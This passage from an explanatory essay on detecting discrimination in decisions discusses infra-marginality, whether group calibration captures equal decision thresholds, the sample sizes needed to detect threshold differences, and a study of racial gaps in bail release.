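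Simpler comparisons can miss that a doctor uses different thresholds for different groups. Treatment rates differ between groups whose risks differ, even if the doctor uses one threshold for everyone. The share of treated patients who turn out to need treatment is also a poor guide, because it depends on patients far from the threshold. Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality. In the following invented example, a doctor treats patients in group A at 20% risk or above and patients in group B at 40% or above.

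| | Risks of patients she sends home | Risks of patients she treats |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | all 10% | half 30%, half 70% |
| Group B | five-sixths 5%, one-sixth 35% | all 50% |

In both groups, half of the patients she treats are having a heart attack, and so are 10% of those she sends home. Yet she treats patients in group A who have a 30% chance of a heart attack and sends home patients in group B who have a 35% chance.

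Laidlaw and Russell's Lemma 5.2 relates c to a standard fairness criterion called group calibration. A decision rule meets this criterion if it is equivalent to a single cut-off on some score, and people with the same score are equally likely to need a yes whichever group they belong to. Laidlaw and Russell claim that a fully informed decision maker with the same c for every group meets the criterion, which is correct because q itself can serve as the score. They also claim that she fails it if her values of c differ and some cases lie between them. The example contradicts this second claim under their definition, because the score can be 1 for patients she treats and 0 for the rest, and patients with the same score then have the same average risk in both groups. Comparing c directly is therefore a stricter test than group calibration, and probably closer to what most people mean by equal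 treatment.

The observer needs as many decisions from a small group as from a large one. For both estimates to be within 0.01 with 95% confidence, he needs 439 decisions from each group if risks are evenly spread. If one group makes up 2% of patients, he must wait for about 22,000 decisions in total, which takes three years at twenty a day. If he does not know which rules the doctor considers, he may need at least 4,600 decisions from the small group, as with Anna and Beth, which would take more than thirty years.

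A judge with 5,000 cases would have heard only 100 from such a group. For 100 cases, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.044, so the observer could easily miss a difference as large as the one between the 10th- and 90th-percentile radiologists in Chan and colleagues' study.

Errors in q are a greater danger here than small samples, because they can make c appear to differ between groups when it doesn't. Suppose the records of uninsured patients are less complete, and the observer overestimates their risk by 5 percentage points near the threshold. A doctor with c = 0.2 for everyone will appear to have c = 0.25 for the uninsured, and adding more of her decisions will make the evidence against her look stronger.

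*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) uses the nearly random assignment of judges to estimate only the average risk of misconduct for each race, which is much easier than estimating q for every defendant. It finds that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City comes from the disparate impact of the judges' decisions. That figure covers unequal treatment from any source, including mistaken predictions, so it does not show whether judges apply a different c to each group. Studying the sources required a more detailed model of how judges decide, which gave evidence that racial bias was one of them.
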